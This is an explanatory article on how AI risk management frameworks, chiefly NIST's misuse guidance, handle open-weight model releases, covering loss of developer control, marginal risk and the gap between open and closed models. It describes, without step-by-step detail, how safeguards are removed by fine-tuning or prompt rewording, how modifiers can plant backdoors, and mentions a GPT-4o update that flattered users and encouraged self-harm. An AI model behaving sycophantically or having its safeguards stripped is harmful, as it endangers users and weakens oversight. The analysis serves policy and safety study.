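# Open-weight and open-source models in AI risk management frameworks

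## Open-weight release and the risk management cycle

An AI risk management framework is a set of procedures for finding out what harm a model could do, deciding how much of that harm is acceptable, and keeping within that limit. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it over the internet, while others publish the model itself, so that anyone can copy it and run it elsewhere. Many of the usual remedies for harm, such as banning a user or withdrawing a faulty version, work only while the developer runs the model.

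### What a person gets by downloading a model

A language model consists of an architecture, which lays out how its calculations fit together; the code that runs it; and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

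People who download a model's weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, without an account and without the developer seeing what they do. Researchers can also record the model's internal values as it runs. Anyone with some skill can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Modifiers (people who change a released model) can also merge it with another model or compress it to reduce the memory it needs. They can then upload the result, called a derivative, to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, where others can build on it.

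Open-weight models are easier to download than to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the hardware, money and skill to use it). It estimates that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more, even at reduced precision, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. The largest models have grown since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that they take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, and that a single machine with consumer graphics cards almost certainly cannot run the model.

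The need for expertise and hardware limits who can misuse a frontier model directly, though less than it might seem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the modified version for everyone else. Later users then don't need the expertise, but they still need the hardware or someone willing to rent it to them.

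### Open-weight and open-source

People often call all of these models "open source", but most are not. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable in practice, the developer must also supply the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

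The data requirement caused the most argument. A developer must describe all the training data but may withhold data that it cannot legally share. Critics wanted all of it released, arguing that nobody can fully reproduce or check a system otherwise. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing records. Brockmeier (2024), in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, called the definition "somewhat controversial" within days of its announcement. Even the softer rule is demanding. When volunteers applied it to existing models, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The Linux Foundation's looser alternative, the Model Openness Framework, grades releases in three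 tiers (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, 2025).

The weights matter most for risk management because someone with them can retrain a model for harm without the original training data. Missing data and code hinder people checking the model, who can test its behaviour but cannot trace the source of a flaw. The definition of open-source AI also requires that it be usable "for any purpose", so a model whose licence forbids weapons work, for example, does not qualify, however much else its developer publishes.

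### From hosted access to full publication

Between a closed model and a fully open one lie several intermediate options.

| Release option | What an outsider gets | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Answers to prompts | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Structured access | Deeper access for vetted researchers or auditors | Yes, while the model stays on the developer's servers |
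| Controlled download | A copy of the weights, for approved users | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Open weights | A copy of the weights, for anyone | No |
| Open-source AI | The same, with training code and data information | No |

A developer can move down this table at any time, but it cannot move back up after publishing the weights. It can also use more than one row. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API for about twelve days before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues note that even when a model is closed, hosted fine-tuning can override its safety training.

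### The benefits of openness

Openness has benefits as well as risks, which makes risk management harder. Some research on how models reason and how to make them safe requires access to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relies on open weights for part of its research. Open weights also let independent researchers compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour and attack the model with the same tools that a real adversary would use.

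Open-weight release also benefits deployers, the organisations that put a model to use. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own premises, so that no data goes back to the developer, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can adapt the model to a specialised task or to a language that the developer neglected. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run, for attackers as well as deployers. In tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, on tasks that both solved every time.

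Open weights also help competition by letting small firms and poorer countries build on a frontier model without paying to train one, which spreads both the profits and the say over how AI develops. Tse and colleagues list all of these benefits and accept, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that they may outweigh the added risk. They don't quantify any of the benefits, so their comparison of benefits and risks is a matter of judgement. Marcus is more sceptical, arguing in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that open-weight releases take advantage of the good reputation of open source while offering few of its benefits. This criticism is fair on transparency but much less so on privacy and price, where access to the weights is enough to provide the benefit.

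### The cycle, followed through one model

Tse and colleagues set out six stages of risk management and cover monitoring within two of them, though it could be counted as a seventh. To illustrate the stages, suppose a company has trained a model, Larch, that is unusually good at writing and repairing software.

The company starts by *identifying* risks. A model that repairs security flaws can also find them for an attacker, so the company lists cyberattacks first. It also lists accidents, such as a hidden fault in Larch that spreads to every product built on it.

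Next the company *sets thresholds*. It should do so before seeing any results, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be set just above the model's score. Suppose the company chooses two thresholds. If Larch can break into a simulated office network in more than one attempt in ten, it needs stronger safeguards. If it succeeds in more than five in ten, the company will not release it. Tse and colleagues call the first limit a yellow line and the second a red line.

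In *analysis*, testers measure how often Larch can break into the network, and it succeeds in three of ten attempts. *Evaluation* means comparing that result with the thresholds. Larch has crossed the yellow line but not the red one, so the company may go ahead only with more protection.

That protection is the *mitigation* stage. The company trains Larch to refuse requests for help with attacks, verifies its users' identities, and adds a filter that screens answers. The testers then try again. The residual risk is what they can still get out of Larch, and the company has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

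Mitigation before release can have only a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the upgrade's gain.

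Once Larch is in use, the company *monitors* it. Staff read abuse reports and look for suspicious patterns in the logs. If they find customers using Larch to write fraudulent emails, a danger nobody had listed, they add it to the list and the cycle starts again. *Governance* applies at every stage and determines who may approve a release, who can stop one, who checks the testers' work, and what the public gets to know.

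Suppose the company publishes Larch's weights instead. The identity checks, the filter and the logs run on its own servers, so they don't apply to copies run elsewhere. The score of three in ten also no longer describes what a stranger could get from the model after retraining it.

### Four kinds of framework

Developers meet some version of this cycle in four kinds of document:

- General voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe good practice for organisations of every sort, and nobody has to follow them.
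- Government misuse guidelines, such as NIST's draft guidance on dual-use foundation models, advise the developers of highly capable models on how to prevent deliberate harm.
- Companies' own safety frameworks, such as Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, are public commitments about which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.
- Binding law, of which the EU AI Act is the leading example, places duties on developers and penalises those who ignore them.

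### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. They are months behind the leading closed models. If the gap were years, publishing weights would add little to what people could already do with older tools.

The most careful estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026 AISI reported that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attempt whole attacks alone on simulated networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5,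 released almost seven months earlier.

The longer figure rests on weaker evidence because AISI has only a few simulated networks, all without active defenders. The true gap may be slightly smaller, since the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. AISI also warned against applying the result to other capabilities, or assuming that open models would soon repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

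For a while that caution looked wise. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, then closed much of the distance. In December, AISI reported that it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better-defended networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). AISI judges that the gap has broadly held since July while openly available models have become more capable. A steady gap offers little reassurance because the closed models are also becoming more dangerous.

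Measures of general ability point to a similar lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The top American one, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. The strongest open-weight models therefore come from China, where Kimi's developer, Moonshot, competes with Z.AI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

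In Raschka's figures, the gap between open-weight and closed models has not narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The figures leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer. The gap to released models is more useful to defenders, though, because it is roughly how long they can use the best closed models to prepare before anyone can download similar abilities without the safeguards.

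## The assumption that developers keep control after release

By publishing Larch's weights, the company in the last section gave up its identity checks, its filter and its logs for every copy outside its own servers. Critics of AI risk management frameworks think this loss undermines the frameworks themselves. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frameworks rely on access controls (safeguards that work only while the developer runs the model) to bring risk down to an acceptable level.
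2. Publishing the weights removes those controls for good.
3. The frameworks offer no adequate substitute.
4. So the frameworks do not manage the risk of open releases.

Tse and colleagues make this criticism in the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues supply much of the technical case for it in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). They point out that the developers of leading closed models depend on a mix of safety training, filters and enforcement of usage rules, none of which gives reliable assurance once anyone can download the weights. However, they do not go as far as the critics. They describe the science of managing open-weight models as young and set out 16 research problems that, if solved, could improve it.

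NIST's guidance on misuse is a good test of the argument because it is detailed and NIST intends it for both open and closed models.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called NIST AI 800-1, is voluntary guidance for developers of large general-purpose models that are good at dangerous tasks, such as finding ways into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. It also covers models that somebody could easily modify to do these tasks, and it applies even if the developer has added safeguards against such uses. The guidance covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

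NIST's guidance on the misuse risks of dual-use AI models is still a draft, and its prospects are unclear. NIST released a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and took comments on the second until 15 March 2025. Five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order it was partly based on. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), which was updated in March 2026, describes the guidance as an active initiative, but only as of August 2025.

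The second draft has seven objectives. Publishing the weights affects each of them differently.

| Objective | After publication | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Survives | The developer can still work out who might misuse the model and how, but has to include people who will retrain it |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Changes target | The plan must be complete before release, since later lessons can only improve the next model |
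| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Lapses | Nobody needs to steal a public file |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Changes target | Testers must measure what an attacker could turn the model into |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Changes target | Among the developer's own safeguards, only those inside the weights go with the model |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Mostly lapses | The developer cannot see or stop private use, though it can collect reports and ask others to act |
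| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Survives | Deployers and modifiers need the information more than before |

The duty to guard the weights is the only one that ends completely when a developer releases a model. It still applies to models the developer has not released, such as the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained with cyberattack material.

Measurement adapts well to open release. NIST already recommends that testers fine-tune a model to get the best performance out of it, try it without its safeguards, and allow for attackers who have more time or money than they do. It also recommends finding out how much access a red team (people employed to attack the model) needs in order to succeed, from an ordinary API account up to possession of the weights. A developer planning an open release already knows that attackers will have the weights.

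Monitoring practices don't adapt well to open-weight models. A developer can still reward people who report flaws, but it can fix those flaws only in a new version, which nobody has to install. NIST's recommendation that developers promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers also matters less, because people who have the weights don't need an account to test the model.

So most of NIST's objectives don't depend on access controls, and the first premise looks exaggerated. But identifying, measuring and disclosing a risk don't reduce it by themselves. That takes mitigation and a response to misuse, and NIST's advice on these depends much more on control of the model. An appendix to the draft gives 20 examples of mitigations, and by a rough count, seven make sense only while the weights are private. They include blocking suspicious requests, restricting the users who send them and rolling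 a model back to an earlier version, which are all routine for a company that runs a chatbot.

An open developer can still use the remaining examples. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and use training methods that make those refusals harder to remove. It can also support protections outside the model, such as DNA manufacturers screening their orders, which works equally well whichever model a would-be attacker has used. The training measures last only until somebody undoes them, and testing is needed to find out how long that takes.

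The first premise also assumes that there is a risk to reduce. If a model would be acceptably safe without safeguards, publishing it doesn't remove any safeguards it needed. In their response to NIST's first draft, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the size and training parts of NIST's definition. They thought that few of them, if any, posed serious risks. That view was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to hold now that an open-weight model has performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

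### What publication takes away

Casper and colleagues give six reasons why open weights are hard to manage:

- Users can switch off any safety tool that sits outside the model, such as a filter, even if the developer supplies it with the weights.
- Users can tamper with the model itself, by fine-tuning or other means, to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities.
- Copies spread quickly, and nobody can call them back.
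- Nobody can monitor or moderate their use from one place.
- A model may pass through many modifiers, often in different countries, and any of them can introduce a fault or a hidden backdoor.
- Researchers struggle to find out where a model has spread, what people use it for and what effects it has.

The most concrete evidence is on tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious.

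The lack of information about how open-weight models are used gets less attention, but it weakens the part of NIST's guidance that otherwise applies best to them. NIST recommends identifying a new model's risks by looking at how people have misused similar models already in circulation. If those models are open-weight, much of that evidence may never reach anyone. A developer that doesn't learn how its released model was used therefore has less evidence for assessing its next one.

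Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate how developers lose the ability to recall a model once they release its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model offered through ChatGPT. Outside evaluation after the release found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. The comparison isn't evidence that gpt-oss did any harm.

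If a fault like GPT-4o's had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hosting platforms to take down the old one. This might have worked quite well. A firm that uses the model to answer customers does not want it to encourage self-harm, and would switch as soon as it heard about the problem. It might not hear, though, since OpenAI has no list of the people running its open models. A fraudster who found the old version useful would keep using it. Being unable to recall a model is therefore much more serious for misuse, the subject of NIST's guidance, than for accidents.

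The second premise needs a small correction, though it is correct for the users whom access controls are meant to stop. A developer that also offers the model through its own service keeps its controls there, and many people will use that service because they can't afford the hardware for the largest models. Withdrawing a model from distribution can also make it much harder to get, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. But neither measure affects copies that people already have, and someone who expects a ban can avoid the developer's service altogether.

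### What NIST offers in place of control

The third premise is the hardest to judge because NIST offers substitutes and their adequacy is disputed. Three of them apply directly to open weights: releasing a model in stages, leaving a margin of safety, and working with hosting platforms.

NIST suggests offering a model through an API before releasing its weights, to learn about its effects. While the developer hosts the model, it can read the logs, fix faults and decide not to release the weights. But it learns only from people who use the hosted version, and anyone who plans to remove the model's refusals has good reason to wait for the weights. A short hosted stage also limits what the developer can learn, and Moonshot allowed less than two weeks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. NIST does not suggest how long the stage should last or which findings should stop the release.

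Staged release can do more lasting good if the early users are defenders. NIST gives the example of letting cybersecurity professionals use a model to fix bugs before the public gets it. A flaw they fix stays fixed after the weights are released, however others modify the model. This benefit doesn't require the developer to keep control, but people do have to install the fixes in time.

The margin of safety is a buffer in case a model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in tests. NIST recommends considering a larger margin where the possible harm is more severe or less certain, since attackers keep finding new ways to improve a model and get around its safeguards. Larch scored three in ten, below the company's limit of five. On the company's servers, that gap might be wide enough, because staff who see attackers getting better results can tighten the filter. After publication,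 the same gap has to cover every improvement anyone makes to Larch for as long as people use it. The margin for an open release should therefore be larger, perhaps much larger. NIST gives no method for calculating its size and does not recommend a larger margin specifically for open weights.

NIST also suggests that hosting platforms adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and that they look for and report evidence of it. It advises developers to keep a channel open for reports of misuse and to work with platforms against versions that modifiers have distributed in order to cause harm. These measures can remove a dangerous derivative from a popular site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. They also depend on the cooperation of platforms, which, like developers, don't have to follow the guidance.

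NIST's later work suggests that it has not solved the problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three NIST workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It lists the difficulty of tracking the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring. One participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The report also leaves open who should monitor deployed systems and who should fix problems after an incident. It collects other people's views and was not meant to settle these questions, but it came out 14 months after the second draft of the misuse guidance, which does assign monitoring tasks to developers and platforms.

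The substitutes are probably adequate for a model that stays well below the developer's limit even after a serious attempt to make it more dangerous. If a model is close to the limit, none of them can bring the risk back down should it prove higher than expected, so the only strong measure left is to withhold the weights. NIST's guidance allows for this, recommending that developers who cannot manage the risk adequately consider a delay or a more limited deployment.

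This weakens the critics' conclusion. Refusing to publish is a way of managing risk, so a framework that leads a developer to refuse has worked. The argument does show that NIST's guidance helps an open developer mainly before release. If the developer releases a model it should have withheld, the guidance is of little help afterwards.

### How the guidance changed between drafts

NIST was more direct about this in its first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The main differences that affect open weights are these:

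| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of sharing weights on monitoring and response | An explicit warning that it can significantly limit both | No such warning in the practices |
| Copies that attackers run themselves | Developers should consider other ways to detect patterns of malicious use | Developers should allow for differences in how they deployed the model, and monitor hosting platforms among other channels |
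| Condition for widening access | Misuse risk must be within the organisation's tolerance | The decision should rest on the available safeguards and how well they work |
| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |
| Staged release | Widen the audience gradually | The same, and consider an API before publishing weights |
| Difficulty of rolling back published weights | In an appendix | In an appendix |

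NIST's second draft keeps the limit on acceptable risk, but only by recommending that developers record why they judged a deployment to be within their risk tolerance. This is weaker than a condition that must be met before release. The margin of safety changed in a similar way. In the first draft, it was the gap between the estimated risk and the most risk the organisation would tolerate, so it set how far below its own limit a developer should stay. In the second, it is the gap between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world. It therefore allows for error in the tests, and the developer has to work out how it relates to a limit.

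*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says that NIST revised the text to make it proportionate and useful for developers of open models. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and several wanted a change of this kind. Schuett and colleagues recommended treating developers of open models differently, as part of a broader call for practices proportionate to the risk. SIIA, a software industry association, complained that the draft assumed all dual-use models were alike. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

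Other readers had valued the bluntness. In *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Titus and Langevin (2024) praised the warning about monitoring and response, calling such candour crucial to realistic risk assessment. They also asked for a staged process of development and release. The second draft covers staged release more fully but omits the sentence they praised.

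The revision made the guidance more practical for open developers by giving them more actions to take and more partners to work with. It also made it easier for them to overlook the control they give up when they release a model. A developer who reads only the seven objectives of the second draft will learn that it may not always be possible to reduce access to a model, but not that publishing the weights is the main reason. NIST could have added the new advice and kept that warning next to it.

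### The AI Risk Management Framework and the deployer

NIST's older and broader AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI. It covers accidents, unfairness and loss of privacy as well as misuse, and groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies them to models that produce text, images and other content. Neither document seems to have changed much since. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unofficial guide, a revision was pending in April 2026 but NIST had not published a draft. The same site's page on the profile, *NIST AI 600-1*, lists no updates as of early 2026.

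The framework appears to depend even more on control than the misuse guidance does. In a passage that Titus and Langevin quote, NIST says that when an AI system presents the highest risks, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can reduce them. The framework also recommends having the means to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in ways its owner did not intend, and naming the people responsible for doing so. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop work on the next version and shut down its own service, but it can't deactivate the copies that others hold.

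A hospital that downloads an open-weight model to summarise patients' notes and runs it on its own machines can switch it off the same afternoon that a doctor spots a dangerous error. It can also keep logs, collect complaints from staff, filter the output and go back to an earlier version. The hospital can therefore do almost everything that the framework recommends about monitoring and deactivation.

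The hospital even has some control that customers of a closed model lack. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT users could not decline the faulty version, and they got the old one back only when OpenAI restored it. The hospital's model changes only when the hospital changes it, so staff can test each new version first, but nobody else will fix the model for them.

The framework's provisions on third parties also suit the hospital, with the developer as the third party. They recommend that an organisation monitor the risks of components it gets from others, include pre-trained models in its regular maintenance, and plan for the failure of a third party's system. The Generative AI Profile adds more specific actions. One is to monitor the quality and trustworthiness of a model's output in real time, which Titus and Langevin wanted to see in the misuse guidance. The profile lists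 this under the provision on pre-trained models, so it is advice for an organisation that builds on somebody else's model.

In its guidance on deactivation, the profile recommends planning how to tell the people affected that a system is going out of service, including the reasons and any alternatives. It does apply this recommendation to open-source models. A hospital would give this notice when it shuts a system down, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do little more than give the notice.

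So the framework fits a deployer considerably better than it fits a developer, but a deployer may lack the information to do what NIST recommends. For example, the profile includes actions on documenting how a developer chose its training data and checked its quality, but a hospital that downloads only the weights can't reconstruct those records. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops made the same complaint, describing an "information asymmetry" that makes monitoring harder. A large bank can make up for some of the missing information by testing the model itself, but a small clinic that picked its model from a list of popular downloads probably can't.

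The other reservation is that deployers can prevent only the harms that come from their own use of a model. If the hospital follows every recommendation, its patients are safer, but the victims of a criminal who downloaded the same model are not. The criminal is technically a deployer too, but is unlikely to adopt a voluntary framework. Everyone who takes a copy gains control of the model, and the framework works only for those who want to use it well. Relying on deployers is therefore a useful answer to the criticism for faulty summaries and leaked records, but not for cyberattacks or biological weapons, the harms for which NIST wrote its separate guidance on misuse.

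### Control over closed models is imperfect too

Defenders of open release can reply that the argument compares open models with an ideal that closed models don't meet. NIST's own second draft describes safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle" and gives the example of models that refuse a harmful request until somebody rewords it. Casper and colleagues agree that closed models are vulnerable to such prompts. They add that several of the studies they cite on removing safeguards by fine-tuning used hosted fine-tuning.

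Closed weights may also leak. NIST devotes an objective to protecting them from outsiders and dishonest employees. It recommends developing a model that depends on secrecy only if the developer has dealt with the risk of theft. Someone who steals the weights avoids the developer's filters and logs, just as someone who downloads an open model does.

Developers may also fail to use the control they have. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant said that many organisations do not check whether people are fine-tuning models for forbidden purposes, including producing child sexual abuse material. Others complained about the cost of monitoring and said they could see little of what outside applications do with a model. In the GPT-4o case, the standard example of control working, OpenAI had already released a faulty model to the public.

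This reply does limit how much harm anyone can attribute to publication. Suppose a closed model's access controls stop 60% of serious attempts at misuse. Publishing the weights can then let through at most that 60%, since the other 40% were already succeeding. If the controls stop only 10%, the developer gives up very little protection by publishing. A critic who assumes that closed models are secure will therefore overstate the danger of open ones.

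Such a figure describes a single moment, but control matters most over time. When somebody finds a prompt that gets around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can block it, ban the account and search the logs for others who used it, though it may be slow or careless about doing so. The attacker then has to start again, with some chance of getting caught. With an open model, one person can remove the refusals and share the modified version for anyone to download, and the original developer can't repair those copies.

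The risk of theft doesn't make closed weights equivalent to published ones. It is a reason to guard closed weights better, and a thief may prefer to keep a stolen model private, whereas publication gives it to everybody at once. If a closed model's safeguards are so poor that publishing its weights would make no difference, then the closed model is dangerous as well. The weaknesses of closed models show that hosted access isn't safe by default, but they don't show that a developer loses no control by publishing. How much control it loses depends on how well the model's safeguards were working.

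## What an open release should be compared with

Losing control of a model matters only if somebody then does harm that would not have happened otherwise. The marginal risk of a release is this extra harm, which is the harm expected if the developer publishes the weights minus the harm expected if it doesn't. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search.

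Suppose that criminals break into 100 company networks a year, and that they would use an open-weight model called Larch in 50 break-ins if its developer released it without safeguards. Those 50 are Larch's absolute risk, which counts all the harm people do with a model, whatever else they could have used. Training Larch to refuse requests for help with break-ins cuts the number to 30, which is the residual risk. In 26 of those 30, the criminals would have got in anyway with another tool, so Larch's marginal risk is four break-ins a year, and the total rises from 100 to 104.

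Only the four measures how much harm the company would prevent by withholding Larch. It is also the hardest figure to get, because nobody observes what the criminals would have done without the model. This kind of figure can also mislead when tools are interchangeable. If two published models are equally good at breaking into networks, removing either one alone would change almost nothing, so each has a marginal risk near zero, even if criminals use one or the other in every attack.

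### Six steps for finding the marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a six-step analysis from computer security. One of their two worked examples concerns sexual images of real people, altered or made without their consent. As of early 2024, it ran roughly like this:

1. *Identify the threat.* Individuals and groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram make images of people they know or of public figures.
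2. *Describe the existing risk.* People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot running on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 such images of women.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates takedowns across platforms.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Modifiers can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts find the result much easier to use than Photoshop. Closed developers can enforce limits that users of open models easily get around. Several real cases had already caused harm.
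5. *Ask how easy the new risk is to defend against.* Nobody can stop the spread of models that run on a phone, but platforms can take down versions made specifically for this purpose.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already published.

The paper concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here. It rated the marginal risk low for its other example, automated searching for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools, the paper reported no known cases of criminals succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

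That second conclusion no longer holds up well. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved. Defenders still have a few months' lead, but in AISI's tests, both closed and open-weight models have become far more capable of carrying out attacks since the 2024 result, which did not cover these newer models.

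Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. A study of tailored scam emails described how unskilled criminals could get a model to write them, but didn't examine whether the emails would get past existing filters. A study of pandemic pathogens didn't compare the model's help with what was already on the internet. The one complete study, on child sexual abuse material, found that less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It traced most computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and discussed the weaknesses of several defences.

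An incomplete study may still be right, as the authors say, but it doesn't show that open models add to the risk. It also doesn't show that they add nothing, which some readers have been slower to notice. The authors also accept that their steps cover only known dangers and provide no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

### The NTIA report and what became of it

The idea soon reached American policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and delivered its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in July 2024. Commenters as different as Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported looking at marginal risk.

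For NTIA, a risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from less capable AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines.
- Future open models would add it to whatever the published ones already pose.

Requiring a risk to stand out in all three comparisons is lenient toward open developers, because a risk that looks ordinary in any one of them is excluded from the analysis. But NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

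NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, so it proposed monitoring. It wanted the government to list specific risks and give each one a measurable indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses. Officials would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Any restriction would have to come within that time.

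NTIA's plan was sensible but had two weaknesses, which NTIA admitted. The government couldn't yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. Researchers also mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for blocking a release might come only after the model had been released.

Less than six months later, President Trump rescinded the order behind the report (The Washington Times, 2025). His administration's later AI Action Plan encourages open-weight models and calls for an "AI evaluations ecosystem", according to a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. This preserves some of the evidence-gathering that NTIA had wanted. NTIA had also wanted the government to compel audits and disclosure where appropriate, but Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity does not make companies share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with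 latest executive order* (2026).

AISI's estimates of the lag between open and closed models are close to the runway measurement that NTIA had in mind, though they come from another government and mainly cover cyberattacks. The thresholds tied to responses seem to have no federal successor. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained that what Washington should do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention".

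Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

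### One model against several baselines

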